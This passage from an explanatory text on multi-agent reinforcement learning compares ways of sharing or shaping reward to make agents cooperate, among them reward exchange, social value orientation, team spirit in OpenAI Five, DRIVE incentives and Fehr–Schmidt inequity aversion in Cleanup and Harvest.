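With equal exchange, both games have a self-interest level of 3/5. In each game, a cooperator creates a total reward of 3 for the others and receives half of what the others give away, so cooperating increases the cooperator's own reward when 3(1 − s)/2 > s, or s < 3/5.

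In the cyclical game, players can keep more of their reward if each shares only with the player whose cooperation benefits it. When each gives that player a quarter of its reward, a cooperator gets back a quarter of 3, which equals the three quarters of 1 it would have kept by defecting. Each player can therefore keep 3/4. Sharing with only one player doesn't help in the symmetrical game, where every player depends on both of the others, so the most a player can keep is still 3/5.

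The difference grows with the size of the group.

| Players | Largest share kept with equal exchange, either game | Largest share kept with targeted sharing, cyclical game |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.75 |

In a version where every player affects every other but the effect halves with each step around the circle, targeted sharing lets players keep at least 3/7 of their own reward, however large the group. They need to share only with their immediate neighbours. A designer who knows which agents affect which, as in the dependence graphs of the previous section, can therefore let agents keep much more of their own reward.

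For games small enough to write out as a payoff table, a linear program can find the arrangement that maximises the smallest share any player keeps, while ensuring that no player gains by defecting in any situation. The time needed roughly tripled with each added player, from 0.02 seconds for eight players to 86 seconds for seventeen.

Equal exchange also can't give different roles to identical agents. Willis and colleagues describe a three-player game whose total reward is highest when exactly two players cooperate, but no value of *s* determines which player should defect. Unequal transfers can solve this, but the players must first agree on who will defect, and some of them then keep only 3/11 of their own reward.

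### Transfers and preferences

The exchange formula can describe either a contract that transfers rewards between agents or a preference that the designer adds to an agent's objective. If all agents use the same *s*, each agent learns from the same rewards under both interpretations. The rewards differ when only one agent takes part.

Suppose player 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma hands over 40 per cent of its reward to player 2, and player 2 hands over nothing. Player 2 now cooperates, because cooperating gives player 1 a reward of 3, of which player 2 receives 1.2, while defecting gains it only 1. Player 1 still does better by defecting. It earns 4, keeps 2.4 and hands over 1.6. Both players end up with more than the 1 each would have earned if both had defected without sharing.

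If player 1 instead has a preference that weights player 2's reward at 40 per cent and its own at 60 per cent, it cooperates, because 0.4 × 3 is more than 0.6 × 1. But player 2's incentives haven't changed, so it defects and earns 4 while player 1 earns nothing. Unlike a transfer, which changes the recipient's behaviour, a preference changes only the behaviour of the agent that has it.

A transfer needs enforcement, since each agent would gain by taking its share of the others' rewards and keeping all of its own. Willis and colleagues assume that the agents can make binding agreements and have a currency that they all value equally. They suggest legal contracts, contracts that run automatically as computer code, or programs that inspect one another before acting for their owners. Someone must also know what each agent earned. Even then, a rational agent may refuse to sign. In Chicken, a player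 that expects its opponent to cooperate can earn 4 by defecting but only 3 under the contract.

A preference needs no agreement among the agents, but the designer must be able to set every agent's objective and rely on it not changing. This is easy when one developer trains the whole group, but unrealistic when the agents belong to competing firms.

### Measuring the self-interest level of a long game

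Nobody can write out the payoff table of a game such as Harvest, so Willis and colleagues estimated s* by training agents at different levels of sharing. They reasoned that if even selfish agents learn to cooperate once they share enough, cooperation probably pays from any starting point. They trained separate PPO networks for the agents, with five training runs per game and 9,000 episodes at each stage:

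1. A single agent learns the game alone.
2. More agents join one at a time, all learning from their own rewards, until the group is complete.
3. The agents begin to exchange rewards, and *s* falls in steps until they have a common reward.

In the first stage, the agents learn how the game works before they have to deal with one another. In Cleanup, the growth of apples and waste was scaled to the number of players, because waste in the standard game builds up faster than one agent can clear it.

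Total reward in Harvest collapsed when the group grew to between five and seven agents. In a larger group, each agent bears a smaller share of the loss from slower regrowth, so it gains more by taking an extra apple. In Cleanup, total reward kept rising as agents joined. The agents cleaned at the start of an episode, left when apples appeared and came back only when they ran out.

The table shows the average total reward at the end of training for values of *s* near the threshold, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets. Willis and colleagues compared each average with the best one using Dunnett's test, which accounts for multiple comparisons. A small *p* means chance alone would rarely produce a shortfall that large.

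| Share kept (*s*) | Harvest | *p* | Cleanup | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 295 (171) | 0.01 | 3,646 (416) | 0.00 |
| 0.29 | 540 (45) | best | 4,173 (374) | 0.06 |
| 0.25 | 510 (48) | 0.17 | 4,613 (439) | best |
| 0.22 | 524 (30) | 0.27 | 4,289 (674) | 0.20 |

Here, s* is the largest share of its own reward that each agent could keep with a total reward not significantly worse than the best, using a cut-off of *p* = 0.1. This puts s* between 0.29 and 0.33 in Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 in Cleanup. With seven agents, a common reward means each agent keeps a share of 0.14, so the agents could keep about twice that and still cooperate.

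The Harvest result is clear, since the total nearly doubled between shares of 0.33 and 0.29. The Cleanup result depends on the cut-off. With the more usual cut-off of 0.05, a share of 0.29 would also have passed, and the two games would have had the same estimate. The rule also tends to overestimate s* with few runs, because a real shortfall is then harder to detect.

In Externality Mushrooms, which is not a social dilemma, exchanging rewards slightly lowered the total.

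Whether the transfer is real matters in Cleanup, where one agent in a recorded group became a full-time cleaner and ate nothing. Suppose the other six agents eat 4,600 apples in equal shares. With a real transfer at s = 0.25, the cleaner receives 575 and the others about 671 each. If the exchange is only a preference used in training, the cleaner scores zero and the others about 767 each.

Willis and colleagues checked their estimates with agents that had learned the game alone and went straight into the full group. These agents learned to cooperate at s*, under a common reward and, more slowly, when they kept slightly more than s*, but not when they kept all of their own reward. They did best at s*. Agents that haven't already learned to act selfishly may therefore need less sharing than the estimate suggests, but Willis and colleagues recommend s* because it also gets agents out of a selfish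 equilibrium.

Even with better incentives, seven agents in Harvest collected less than one agent alone. Under a common reward, all seven would have gained if one had harvested while the other six waited in an empty corner, but they never found this strategy.

### Intermediate sharing in SocialJax

Guo and colleagues tried three levels of sharing between individual and common reward in the nine games of SocialJax. They describe each level by a ratio ρ, which is how much an agent values another agent's reward relative to its own. In a group of n agents, each agent keeps a share s = 1 / (1 + ρ(n − 1)). With a ratio of 0.5, an agent keeps two thirds in a group of two, but only a quarter in a group of seven.

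The table gives the average return of the whole group. The last column shows the smallest ratio that reached 95 per cent of the best return, the rule Guo and colleagues use to choose a level.

| Game | Ratio 0.25 | Ratio 0.5 | Ratio 0.75 | Common reward | Smallest adequate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 93 | 162 | 163 | 164 | 0.5 |
| Harvest: Open | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 | 1 |
| Harvest: Closed | 191 | 311 | 323 | 338 | 0.75 |
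| Harvest: Partnership | 136 | 292 | 328 | 342 | 0.75 |
| Clean Up | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 | 0.5 |
| Coop Mining | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 | 0.25 |
| Mushrooms | 342 | 415 | 410 | 398 | 0.5 |
| Gift Refinement | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 | 1 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | 233 | 260 | 226 | 227 | 0.5 |

In Clean Up, agents collected 1,780 apples when they valued another's apple half as much as their own, compared with 970 under a common reward. With seven agents, this ratio of 0.5 corresponds to s = 0.25, the value at which Willis and colleagues had their best result in Cleanup. The agreement is encouraging because the two groups used different versions of the game. The standard deviations at ratios 0.5 and 0.75 were large (340 and 410), so the exact position of the peak is uncertain.

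Guo and colleagues suggest that keeping some individual reward makes credit assignment easier and lazy agents less likely. By the variance rule from earlier sections, if the agents' returns vary independently, halving the weight on teammates' rewards cuts the variance from teammates to a quarter but only halves the incentive to help them.

In Harvest: Open, a ratio of 0.25 barely helped, and the total rose sharply only at 0.5. A ratio of 0.75 reached 393, just below the 95 per cent threshold of 399, so the choice of a full common reward there rests on a difference that is small compared with the standard deviations of 21 and 35. In Gift Refinement, however, any move away from a common reward greatly reduced the group's total, probably because even a modest preference for its own reward can lead an agent to keep its tokens.

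### Social value orientation

Before anyone measured s*, researchers had tried several other ways of mixing rewards. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, borrowed one from social psychology. An agent's social value orientation is a target for how reward should be divided between itself and the others, written as an angle. The actual angle at any moment is

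θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

At 45° the agent earns as much as the others do on average, and at 90° the others earn everything. The agent then learns from

U<sub>i</sub> = r<sub>i</sub> − w × |θ<sub>target</sub> − θ|

where *w* sets how much the target matters. This is a preference, since no reward changes hands. It also differs from reward exchange in that only the division of the reward affects the penalty. An agent with a target of 45° gets no penalty if everyone earns 10, and none if everyone earns 1.

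McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents on Cleanup and on HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples. They drew five agents at random for each episode. In some populations all agents had the same target, and in others the targets varied around an average.

| Population | HarvestPatch: return | HarvestPatch: equality | Cleanup: return | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
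| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The 45° populations did little better than the selfish ones, although they were very equal in HarvestPatch. The formula would lead us to expect this, because agents that all strip the orchard together come close to the target. In the 90° populations, most agents worked for the others and a few took nearly all the apples.

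McKee and colleagues conclude that mixed populations learn more generally useful policies. In HarvestPatch, the median agent earned 27.8 in mixed populations and 15.8 in uniform ones. In Cleanup, it earned 14.4 and 4.2. But they trained no uniform population at 60° or 75°, so the good results of mixed populations with those average angles may be due mostly to the angle itself rather than the mixture. The two kinds of population differed little at 45°, the only average at which they tested both.

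Individual agents behaved as their targets suggest. In two mixed populations that had done well, agents with higher angles cleaned more waste and left the orchard to clean while they could still see apples. In HarvestPatch, agents with higher angles more often spared the last apple in a patch and kept further away from other agents. Overall, agents acted somewhat more selfishly than their targets implied.

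Guo and colleagues ran the same method in SocialJax, and the group's return was highest at 90° in every game. In Clean Up it rose from almost nothing at 22.5° to 51 at 45°, 1,060 at 67.5° and 1,411 at 90°. The last figure is better than the return under a common reward but worse than under the best reward exchange. In Harvest: Open, agents at 90° collected 255, compared with 420 under a common reward, because they left apples unpicked for others.

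Guo and colleagues describe a target of 0° as individualistic, but it differs from ordinary self-interest because the agent is penalised whenever the others earn anything. This probably explains why agents at 0° collected only 6 in Mushrooms and 210 in Coop Mining, while agents that learned only from their own rewards collected 232 and 446. Setting *w* to zero, rather than the target to 0°, gives a selfish baseline.

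### Prosocial learners in stag hunts

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, asked what a designer can achieve by changing just one agent. Their prosocial agent *i* learns from

U<sub>i</sub> = (1 − α) R<sub>i</sub> + α R<sub>j</sub>

where R<sub>j</sub> is its partner's reward. With two players, this is the exchange formula with s = 1 − α, applied as a preference.

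Suppose that in a Stag Hunt, two agents that hunt together get 2 each, an agent that hunts alone gets −3, and an agent that forages gets 1 whatever the other does. A selfish agent should hunt only if it expects its partner to hunt with a probability of at least 0.8. An agent with α = 0.5 also counts its partner's loss when the partner hunts alone, which makes foraging less attractive, so it should hunt if that probability is at least 0.4. Early in training, when both agents still act at random, this difference can determine whether the pair learns to hunt or to forage.

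Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that making either player more prosocial enlarges the range of starting points from which both end up hunting. In their simulations of the two-player game, one prosocial agent worked almost as well as two. Having only one prosocial agent also benefits that agent here, unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a partner that learns to expect hunting has an incentive to hunt too.

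The effect was weaker in other settings. A single prosocial agent had little influence when five agents all played with one another, but a lot when it was the hub connecting the others. In a five-player game where the payoff depended on the lowest effort any player made, coordination stayed poor even when all five were prosocial. In a grid game where the stag chased the nearest agent, one prosocial agent helped little because the agent being chased usually met the stag alone and learned to avoid it.

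### Team spirit in OpenAI Five

OpenAI changed the amount of sharing during training. Its system OpenAI Five played the video game Dota 2, in which two teams of five heroes fight each other. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the reward of each hero as

r<sub>i</sub> = (1 − τ) ρ<sub>i</sub> + τ ρ̄

where ρ<sub>i</sub> is what the hero earned itself, ρ̄ is the team's average, and τ is a setting called team spirit. Since the average includes the hero's own reward, the share it keeps is 1 − 0.8τ.

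| Team spirit (τ) | Share kept (*s*) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.76 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.2 |

OpenAI gave the heroes individual rewards for things like collecting gold to help them learn, but these rewards could lead them away from what was best for the team. Low team spirit at the start let each hero learn basic skills from a clear signal, and high team spirit later trained it to play for the team. Sharing wasn't needed to settle a conflict between owners, because the heroes all had the same goal of winning.

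The original run raised team spirit (τ) from 0.3 to 1. A second run, which started over with a simpler schedule, began raising it from 0.3 to 0.8 after 13 days. It matched the first run's skill before the planned increase to 1. In a separate test of early training, heroes with no team spirit learned fastest at first, but those with values of 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook them. OpenAI expected a value of 1 to be best late in training but did not test this. Both long runs also changed other settings during training, so they don't show how much the schedule contributed.

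Willis and colleagues similarly trained agents on their own rewards before introducing exchange. This order works only if the early rewards teach the skills the group will need, which is one reason to begin Cleanup with a single agent.

### Sharing that agents learn or negotiate

Researchers have also let the agents, rather than the designer, decide how much reward to share. In gifting, an agent has an extra action that gives some of its reward to another agent. In learned incentives, each agent trains a second function that rewards the others according to what they do. Agents can also trade shares in one another's future rewards. Willis and colleagues object that rewarding individual actions requires an agent to choose an amount for every combination of actions in every situation, whereas reward exchange requires one decision before the game starts.

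Payments of a fixed size have another weakness. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, point out that a payment of 1 may be enough to outweigh the temptation to defect today but not after all rewards in the environment have grown tenfold. Their method, DRIVE, ties the payments to the rewards themselves:

1. An agent that did at least as well as it expected tells its neighbours what it earned.
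2. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward minus that amount.
3. The agent adds the lowest reply to its reward, and each neighbour subtracts the lowest reply that it sent.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose a defector earns 4 from a cooperator that has been averaging 0. The reply is −4, so the defector ends up with 0 and the cooperator with 4. Swapping these two payoffs makes cooperation the dominant action at any scale of reward.

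Altmann and colleagues tested DRIVE in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in Coins with two and four agents, and in Harvest with twelve. When rewards stayed the same throughout training, a method with fixed incentives of 1 did about as well as DRIVE in Coins and Harvest. When rewards grew, shrank or fluctuated during training, the fixed incentives lost much of their effect in nearly every case, while DRIVE agents kept cooperating except for brief dips when rewards came close to zero. Learned incentives remained effective in Coins with four agents but became clearly less effective elsewhere.

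DRIVE depends on honest replies. An agent that reports a false difference can impose a penalty on a neighbour that did nothing wrong. If no agent follows the protocol, they all revert to ordinary selfish learning.

Altmann and colleagues didn't test reward exchange, but Willis and colleagues show that multiplying all rewards by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change s*. This gives a fixed share an advantage over a fixed payment. A change that affects only the temptation to defect, such as a higher price for the last fish in a lake, would still change s*.

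### Choosing how much to share

Together, these results suggest the following procedure for choosing *s*.

1. **Decide whether rewards will really change hands.** If one developer trains and owns all the agents, *s* can be a training setting. If the agents have different owners, the exchange needs a contract and a reliable record of what each agent earns.
2. **Calculate s\* if the payoffs are known.** For every situation in which an agent would gain by defecting, work out L / (L + (n − 1)g) and take the smallest result. If each agent depends on only a few others, check whether targeted sharing would let them keep more.
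3. **Otherwise, train groups at several levels.** Ratios of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, together with individual and common reward, are a reasonable start. Include the common reward even if it seems too noisy, because in some games it is the best choice.
4. **Look for a jump in the total and add levels around it.** Five runs per level may not be enough there, since some runs can cooperate while others collapse.
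5. **Start some runs from selfish agents.** If these learn to cooperate as well, the chosen level is less likely to depend on a lucky start.
6. **Keep the largest share that comes close to the best total, then go slightly below it.** At the threshold itself, agents have no reason to prefer cooperation.
7. **Check each agent's final reward.** If the exchange was only a preference, an agent that did the group's unpaid work may have earned nothing.

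The designer should repeat the measurement whenever the number of agents or the temptation to defect changes. If three players cooperate in the symmetrical Prisoner's Dilemma while each keeps 0.55 of its rewards, they would each have to keep less than 0.5 once a fourth player joined, even if the newcomer agreed to share. A later section covers newcomers that refuse.

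## Penalising inequality: how inequity-averse agents learn to cooperate

Reward exchange gives an agent a stake in everything the others earn, whereas inequity aversion penalises it only when its reward differs from theirs. Economists devised this penalty to describe people playing a single game for money, and Hughes and colleagues adapted it for agents that learn over many episodes.

### The Fehr–Schmidt model

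The economists Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), wanted to explain a puzzle from laboratory experiments. People who bargain in pairs usually share fairly evenly, and many pay to punish free riders, yet in competitive markets almost everyone behaves selfishly. Fehr and Schmidt showed that a single utility function can account for most of this if some people dislike unequal outcomes. In a group of N players with payoffs r, the utility of player *i* is

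U<sub>i</sub> = r<sub>i</sub> − [α / (N − 1)] × Σ<sub>j≠i</sub> max(r<sub>j</sub> − r<sub>i</sub>, 0) − [β / (N − 1)] × Σ<sub>j≠i</sub> max(r<sub>i</sub> − r<sub>j</sub>, 0)

The sum after α measures how far other players are ahead of player *i*, so α is the weight of disadvantageous inequity aversion, or envy. The sum after β measures how far player *i* is ahead of others, so β is the weight of advantageous inequity aversion, or guilt. Dividing by N − 1 keeps the penalty from growing just because the group is larger. Inequality among the other players doesn't affect player *i*'s penalty.

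Suppose five players earn 10, 6, 6, 6 and 2, and one of those who earned 6 has α = 1 and β = 0.6. This player is 4 behind one player and 4 ahead of another, so it loses 1 × 4/4 to envy and 0.6 × 4/4 to guilt. Its utility is 6 − 1 − 0.6 = 4.4.

In a two-player game, a player who is ahead and has β = 0.5 is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player. At β = 1, the player would be willing to throw a dollar away to reduce its lead. Fehr and Schmidt thought this implausible and required β to be below 1, but they set no upper limit on α. A player who is behind will give up one dollar if this costs the other player at least (1 + α)/α dollars, which is 1.25 dollars at α = 4.

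They also assumed that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, so α is never smaller than β. To fit the results of bargaining experiments, they gave 30 per cent of people a β of 0, another 30 per cent a β of 0.25 and the remaining 40 per cent a β of 0.6. For α, they gave 30 per cent a value of 0, 30 per cent a value of 0.5, 30 per cent a value of 1 and the last 10 per cent a value of 4.

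### Guilt and envy in the Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, the players' payoffs differ only when one defects and the other cooperates, and then they differ by 4.

| Own move | Other's move | Own payoff | Own utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 4 | 4 − 4β |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | −4α |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 1 |

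Against a cooperator, cooperating is better when 3 > 4 − 4β, or β > 1/4. Against a defector, cooperating gives −4α and defecting gives 1, so defecting is better for every α. Two players with enough guilt (β > 1/4) therefore have two equilibria, mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium because the players are equally badly off, so neither is penalised.

Both players need a β above 1/4 for mutual cooperation to be an equilibrium. If only one does, the other defects regardless, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Fehr and Schmidt point out that this changes when the players move in turn. A selfish player who moves first can expect a partner with a β above 1/4 to copy its move, so it gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting.

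Under reward exchange, by contrast, cooperation became the dominant action once each player kept less than 3/4 of its reward. The two limits are closely related. While a player is ahead of its partner, its utility can be rewritten as

(1 − β) r<sub>i</sub> + β r<sub>j</sub>

This is the exchange formula with s = 1 − β, applied as a preference, so β > 1/4 is the same condition as s < 3/4. While the player is behind, however, its utility is

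(1 + α) r<sub>i</sub> − α r<sub>j</sub>

An inequity-averse player feels guilt only when it earns more than its partner, and it then behaves as if it shared its reward. A player that cooperates with a defector earns less than its partner, so the partner's reward counts against it.

The outcome therefore depends on how often each learner expects the other to cooperate. Cooperating is better when the other player's probability of cooperating, *p*, exceeds (1 + 4α) / (4α + 4β).

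| Envy (α) | Guilt (β) | Probability of cooperation needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.83 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.92 |

With β = 0.6 and no envy (α = 0), two learners that start by choosing at random would move towards cooperation. Raising α to 1 would turn them towards defection, because it makes cooperating with a defector less rewarding.

Larger groups have the same weakness. In the water-supply example, if the other four agents help, the fifth gets 8 by helping and 10 by refusing. Refusing puts it 3 ahead of each of the others, so it helps if 10 − 3β < 8, or β > 2/3. This again matches reward exchange, where agents had to keep less than one third. If one of the five is selfish and never helps, each of the other four is ahead of only three agents when it refuses, and behind the selfish one when it helps. Even without envy, it needs a β above 0.89 to keep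 helping, and with an α of 1 it needs a β above 1.22.

### When players can punish one another

Fehr and Schmidt found similar limits in public goods games, where each player decides how much money to contribute and everyone receives a return from the total. In a typical experiment with four players, each dollar contributed returns 50 cents to every player. If even one player has a β below 0.5, the only equilibrium is for everyone to contribute nothing. Under the weights they assumed, more than 97 per cent of randomly chosen groups contain at least one such player. In the experiments they reviewed, 73 per cent of the 1,042 participants gave nothing in the final round.

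Envy makes cooperation harder in these games because contributors end up behind the free riders. But it helps cooperation when players can pay to fine one another after seeing the contributions. An envious contributor gains by fining a free rider, so the threat of a fine is credible. In an experiment with such fines, about 80 per cent of people contributed everything in the last round.

One enforcer can be enough. It must have enough guilt to contribute when the others do, and enough envy to pay for the fines. If removing 1 from another player's payoff costs the enforcer *c*, a lone enforcer in a group of N must satisfy

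c < α / [(N − 1)(1 + α)]

The fining beam in Cleanup and Harvest takes 1 reward from the agent that fires it and 50 from the agent it hits, so *c* is 0.02. In a group of five, any α above about 0.09 meets this condition. Punishment in those games therefore takes very little reward from the punisher, although it greatly reduces the group's total.

### Comparing rewards over time

The Fehr–Schmidt formula compares final payoffs. In a game that lasts 1,000 steps, comparing agents' rewards at each step would be misleading because they eat their apples at different moments. If two agents take turns eating one apple, one of them gets an apple more than the other at every step, even though they share equally over time.

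Hughes and colleagues therefore gave each agent a smoothed reward, a decaying running sum of what it has recently earned:

e<sub>i</sub>(t) = γλ e<sub>i</sub>(t − 1) + r<sub>i</sub>(t)

Here γ is the discount factor and λ is a further setting that controls how quickly past rewards fade. The agent then learns from its reward at each step minus the penalties for differences in smoothed reward:

u<sub>i</sub>(t) = r<sub>i</sub>(t) − [α / (N − 1)] × Σ<sub>j≠i</sub> max(e<sub>j</sub>(t) − e<sub>i</sub>(t), 0) − [β / (N − 1)] × Σ<sub>j≠i</sub> max(e<sub>i</sub>(t) − e<sub>j</sub>(t), 0)

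With γλ = 0.95, the two agents that take turns are never more than one apple apart in smoothed reward, and the gap eventually settles at about half an apple. If one of them ate every apple, it would end up 20 ahead. Smoothing therefore distinguishes turn-taking from one agent eating everything, as long as the turns are short. If each turn lasted several hundred steps, whichever agent was eating would still look far ahead.

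Smoothing also changes what the weights mean. If one agent earns *g* more than another at every step, the difference in smoothed reward grows to

g + γλ g + (γλ)² g + … = g / (1 − γλ)

The penalty applies to this larger difference at every step, so the same weight has a much greater effect than in a single game.

| γλ | Steady gap multiplied by | β = 0.05 acts like | α = 5 acts like |
|---|---|---|---|
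| 0 (no smoothing) | 1 | 0.05 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.975 | 40 | 2 | 200 |

Wang and colleagues used 0.975 in their follow-up work. The multiplier builds up gradually, reaching about 8 after ten steps and 18 after fifty when γλ = 0.95, so brief differences incur a smaller penalty than lasting ones.

The same effect appears with a single apple. Suppose an agent that is level with all the others eats an apple, and nobody eats another for a while. With β = 0.05, the agent is penalised 0.05 at once, then 0.0475, and so on. These penalties add up to 1, the value of the apple. If the agent discounts later rewards at γ = 0.99, the penalties total only 0.84, so the apple is still just worth eating.

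A designer therefore can't copy weights from a matrix game or from experiments with people. A β of 0.6, which is common in Fehr and Schmidt's distribution, would act like 12 at γλ = 0.95. An agent that was steadily ahead of all the others would then lose far more through guilt than it gained from eating. Mohamed and colleagues later found that strong guilt made agents stop eating in Cleanup. A designer who changes γ or λ also has to choose α and β again. Multiplying each weight by 1/(1 − γλ) allows a rough comparison of two settings.

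### Testing the model on simple choices

Hughes and colleagues trained their agents with asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C). Each agent had a neural network that chose actions and estimated future reward, and it learned from the experience of 24 copies of the agent playing at the same time. The agents could observe everyone's smoothed reward at every step. The baseline was the same algorithm without the inequality penalties.

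The first check was modelled on the dictator game, in which one person decides how much of a sum to give to a stranger. Most people give between 10 and 50 per cent. In the simulated versions, two agents were in separate rooms and could affect each other only by pressing a button.

| Game | Apples at the start | What the button does |
|---|---|---|
| Dictate | All in the left room | Moves the left agent's uneaten apples to the right room |
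| Give | Twice as many in the left room | Adds apples to the right room at no cost to the left agent |
| Take | Twice as many in the left room | Removes the left agent's uneaten apples, which nobody receives |

The left agent has the button in Dictate and Give, and the right agent has it in Take. Selfish agents have no reason to press it in any of the games, and the baseline agents behaved accordingly. Guilty agents pressed it significantly more often in Dictate and Give, even though doing so in Dictate could only lower their own reward. Envious agents pressed it in Take, where its only effect was to reduce the other agent's reward.

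### Cleanup and Harvest

The main experiments used groups of five agents in Cleanup and Harvest. Hughes and colleagues searched over values of α and β and got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. They tested guilt and envy separately and varied how many agents in each group had the penalty.

| | Guilt | Envy |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | Much higher collective return, if most agents have it | No improvement |
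| Harvest | Small improvement when all five have it | Many more apples eaten, even if only one agent has it, but heavy losses through fines |

In Cleanup, two agents in groups of five guilty agents came to clear large amounts of waste regularly. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) counts guilt among the first methods that got agents to cooperate in this game. According to Hughes and colleagues, guilt encourages cleaning because an agent that is eating while others are not can reduce its penalty by cleaning, which makes apples grow for the others and narrows the gap.

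Guilt had to be widespread to have this effect. Hughes and colleagues say in one place that a large proportion of the group must be guilty, and in another that the group must be uniformly guilty. This fits the water-supply example, where one selfish agent raised the weight the others needed. The requirement also leaves guilty agents open to exploitation by newcomers (see the section on selfish newcomers).

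Envy didn't help in Cleanup. An envious agent can fine those that stay in the orchard, which may push them to try something else, but fines don't make cleaning more attractive than any other way to avoid being fined.

In Harvest, the results were reversed. Agents there have to leave apples alone, and Hughes and colleagues argue that guilt is a noisy signal of when to do so, because whether an agent is ahead depends on which apples happen to be nearby and changes quickly. The formula also suggests that guilt would not stop all five agents from destroying the resource if they harvested at the same rate, since none would be ahead and so none would incur a guilt penalty.

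A single envious agent made Harvest more sustainable by fining the others when they ate too much. Its penalty for earning less reward than the others gave it a reason to fine them. Each fine came soon after the overeating, so the others could learn to avoid it.

The group ate far more apples than the baseline did, but its collective return rose much less because fines are subtracted from it. Each hit lowers that return by 51, so if restraint adds 400 apples to the harvest, eight hits cancel the improvement. Hughes and colleagues call this form of cooperation grossly inefficient and compare it to human experiments in which people spend heavily on punishment.

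*Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports collective rewards of 275 in Cleanup and 750 in Harvest for inequity-averse agents, compared with 89 and 485 for an A3C baseline. The baseline scores come from separate training runs, so the comparison is only approximate. The Harvest results also exclude runs in which one agent never learned to collect apples, because the other four could then conserve them more easily, making the collective reward misleadingly high. The paper reports that Hughes and colleagues excluded such runs too.

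A conference reviewer of the paper by Hughes and colleagues initially objected that the experiments showed an improvement only in selected games with selected settings. Later work partly supports this objection. In a two-agent comparison in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, inequity-averse agents did poorly in both games.

### Delaying the penalty

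Inequity aversion could help by changing both the total value of each behaviour and when the agent learns of the consequences. In Harvest, an agent that strips a patch gains at once. Discounting shrinks the later loss almost to nothing, and the agent also has to work out which of its many earlier actions caused it. A penalty for inequality, which Hughes and colleagues describe as an early warning system, arrives while the agent is still pulling ahead of the others.

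To test this, they delayed the penalties for inequality (guilt in Cleanup and envy in Harvest), and the benefit disappeared in both games.

The result shows that penalties for inequality must be well timed for the agents to cooperate. A late guilt penalty may reach an eater after it has gone to clean, and so discourage cleaning. The envy penalty is supposed to make an agent fine others at the moment when they eat too much. If it comes later, the agent may fine others that have already stopped, and they can't learn from the fine what they did wrong.

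The test doesn't completely separate the timing of the penalty from its strength. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty that arrives 100 steps late counts for 37 per cent as much when the agent chooses its action. An experiment could raise α or β to compensate. If the benefit still did not return, the evidence that inequity aversion helps with credit assignment would be stronger.

The warning is also limited because smoothed rewards reflect only what an agent has already earned. An agent that has just cleaned the river has a low smoothed reward even if many apples are about to grow for it. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that relying on past outcomes works badly in games with a lot of randomness.

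### An argument from short-term payoffs

In their appendix, Hughes and colleagues give a theoretical reason why guilt and envy should help. They consider a large group over a period so short that defecting hasn't yet done any visible damage. A cooperator earns *c* and a defector earns *d*, with *d* > *c*, however many others cooperate. On a Schelling diagram, these payoffs are two flat lines, with the defectors' line above the cooperators'.

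The appendix swaps the main text's letters, using α for guilt and β for envy. Readers who use both need to swap them back, or they will put the tuned weights in the wrong formulas. The versions below keep α for envy and β for guilt.

Let *q* be the fraction of the group that cooperates. With guilt, cooperators still get *c*, because they are not ahead of anyone. A defector is ahead of every cooperator by *d* − *c*, so it gets

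d − β(d − c)q

The defectors' line now slopes down as cooperation spreads. Hughes and colleagues say it falls below the cooperators' line in some region, which would allow cooperation to sustain itself even in the short term. But by their formula, this happens only where *q* > 1/β, so β must be greater than 1. The limit is stricter than the 1/4 in the Prisoner's Dilemma because cooperating doesn't yet benefit anyone over such a short period. The agent gives up reward just to reduce its lead, which Fehr and Schmidt considered implausible for people.

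Smoothing can increase the effective size of β. A β of 0.05 acts like 1 when γλ is 0.95 and like 2 when γλ is 0.975. At an effective β of 2, guilt makes cooperation worthwhile once more than half of the group cooperates. The small β that worked in the experiments may therefore be large enough to meet the theory's requirement, but only because reward differences build up over many steps.

With envy, a cooperator loses reward because it is behind the defectors:

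c − α(d − c)(1 − q)

The argument then assumes that envious cooperators fine defectors, and that the fines also grow with the cooperators' disadvantage. If κ is the strength of the fines, a defector gets

d − κ(d − c)(1 − q)

where κ is larger than α. (The appendix writes both weights as β with different subscripts, although κ describes punishment rather than the defector's own envy.) Cooperation pays more where 1 − *q* > 1/(κ − α), so κ must exceed α by more than 1.

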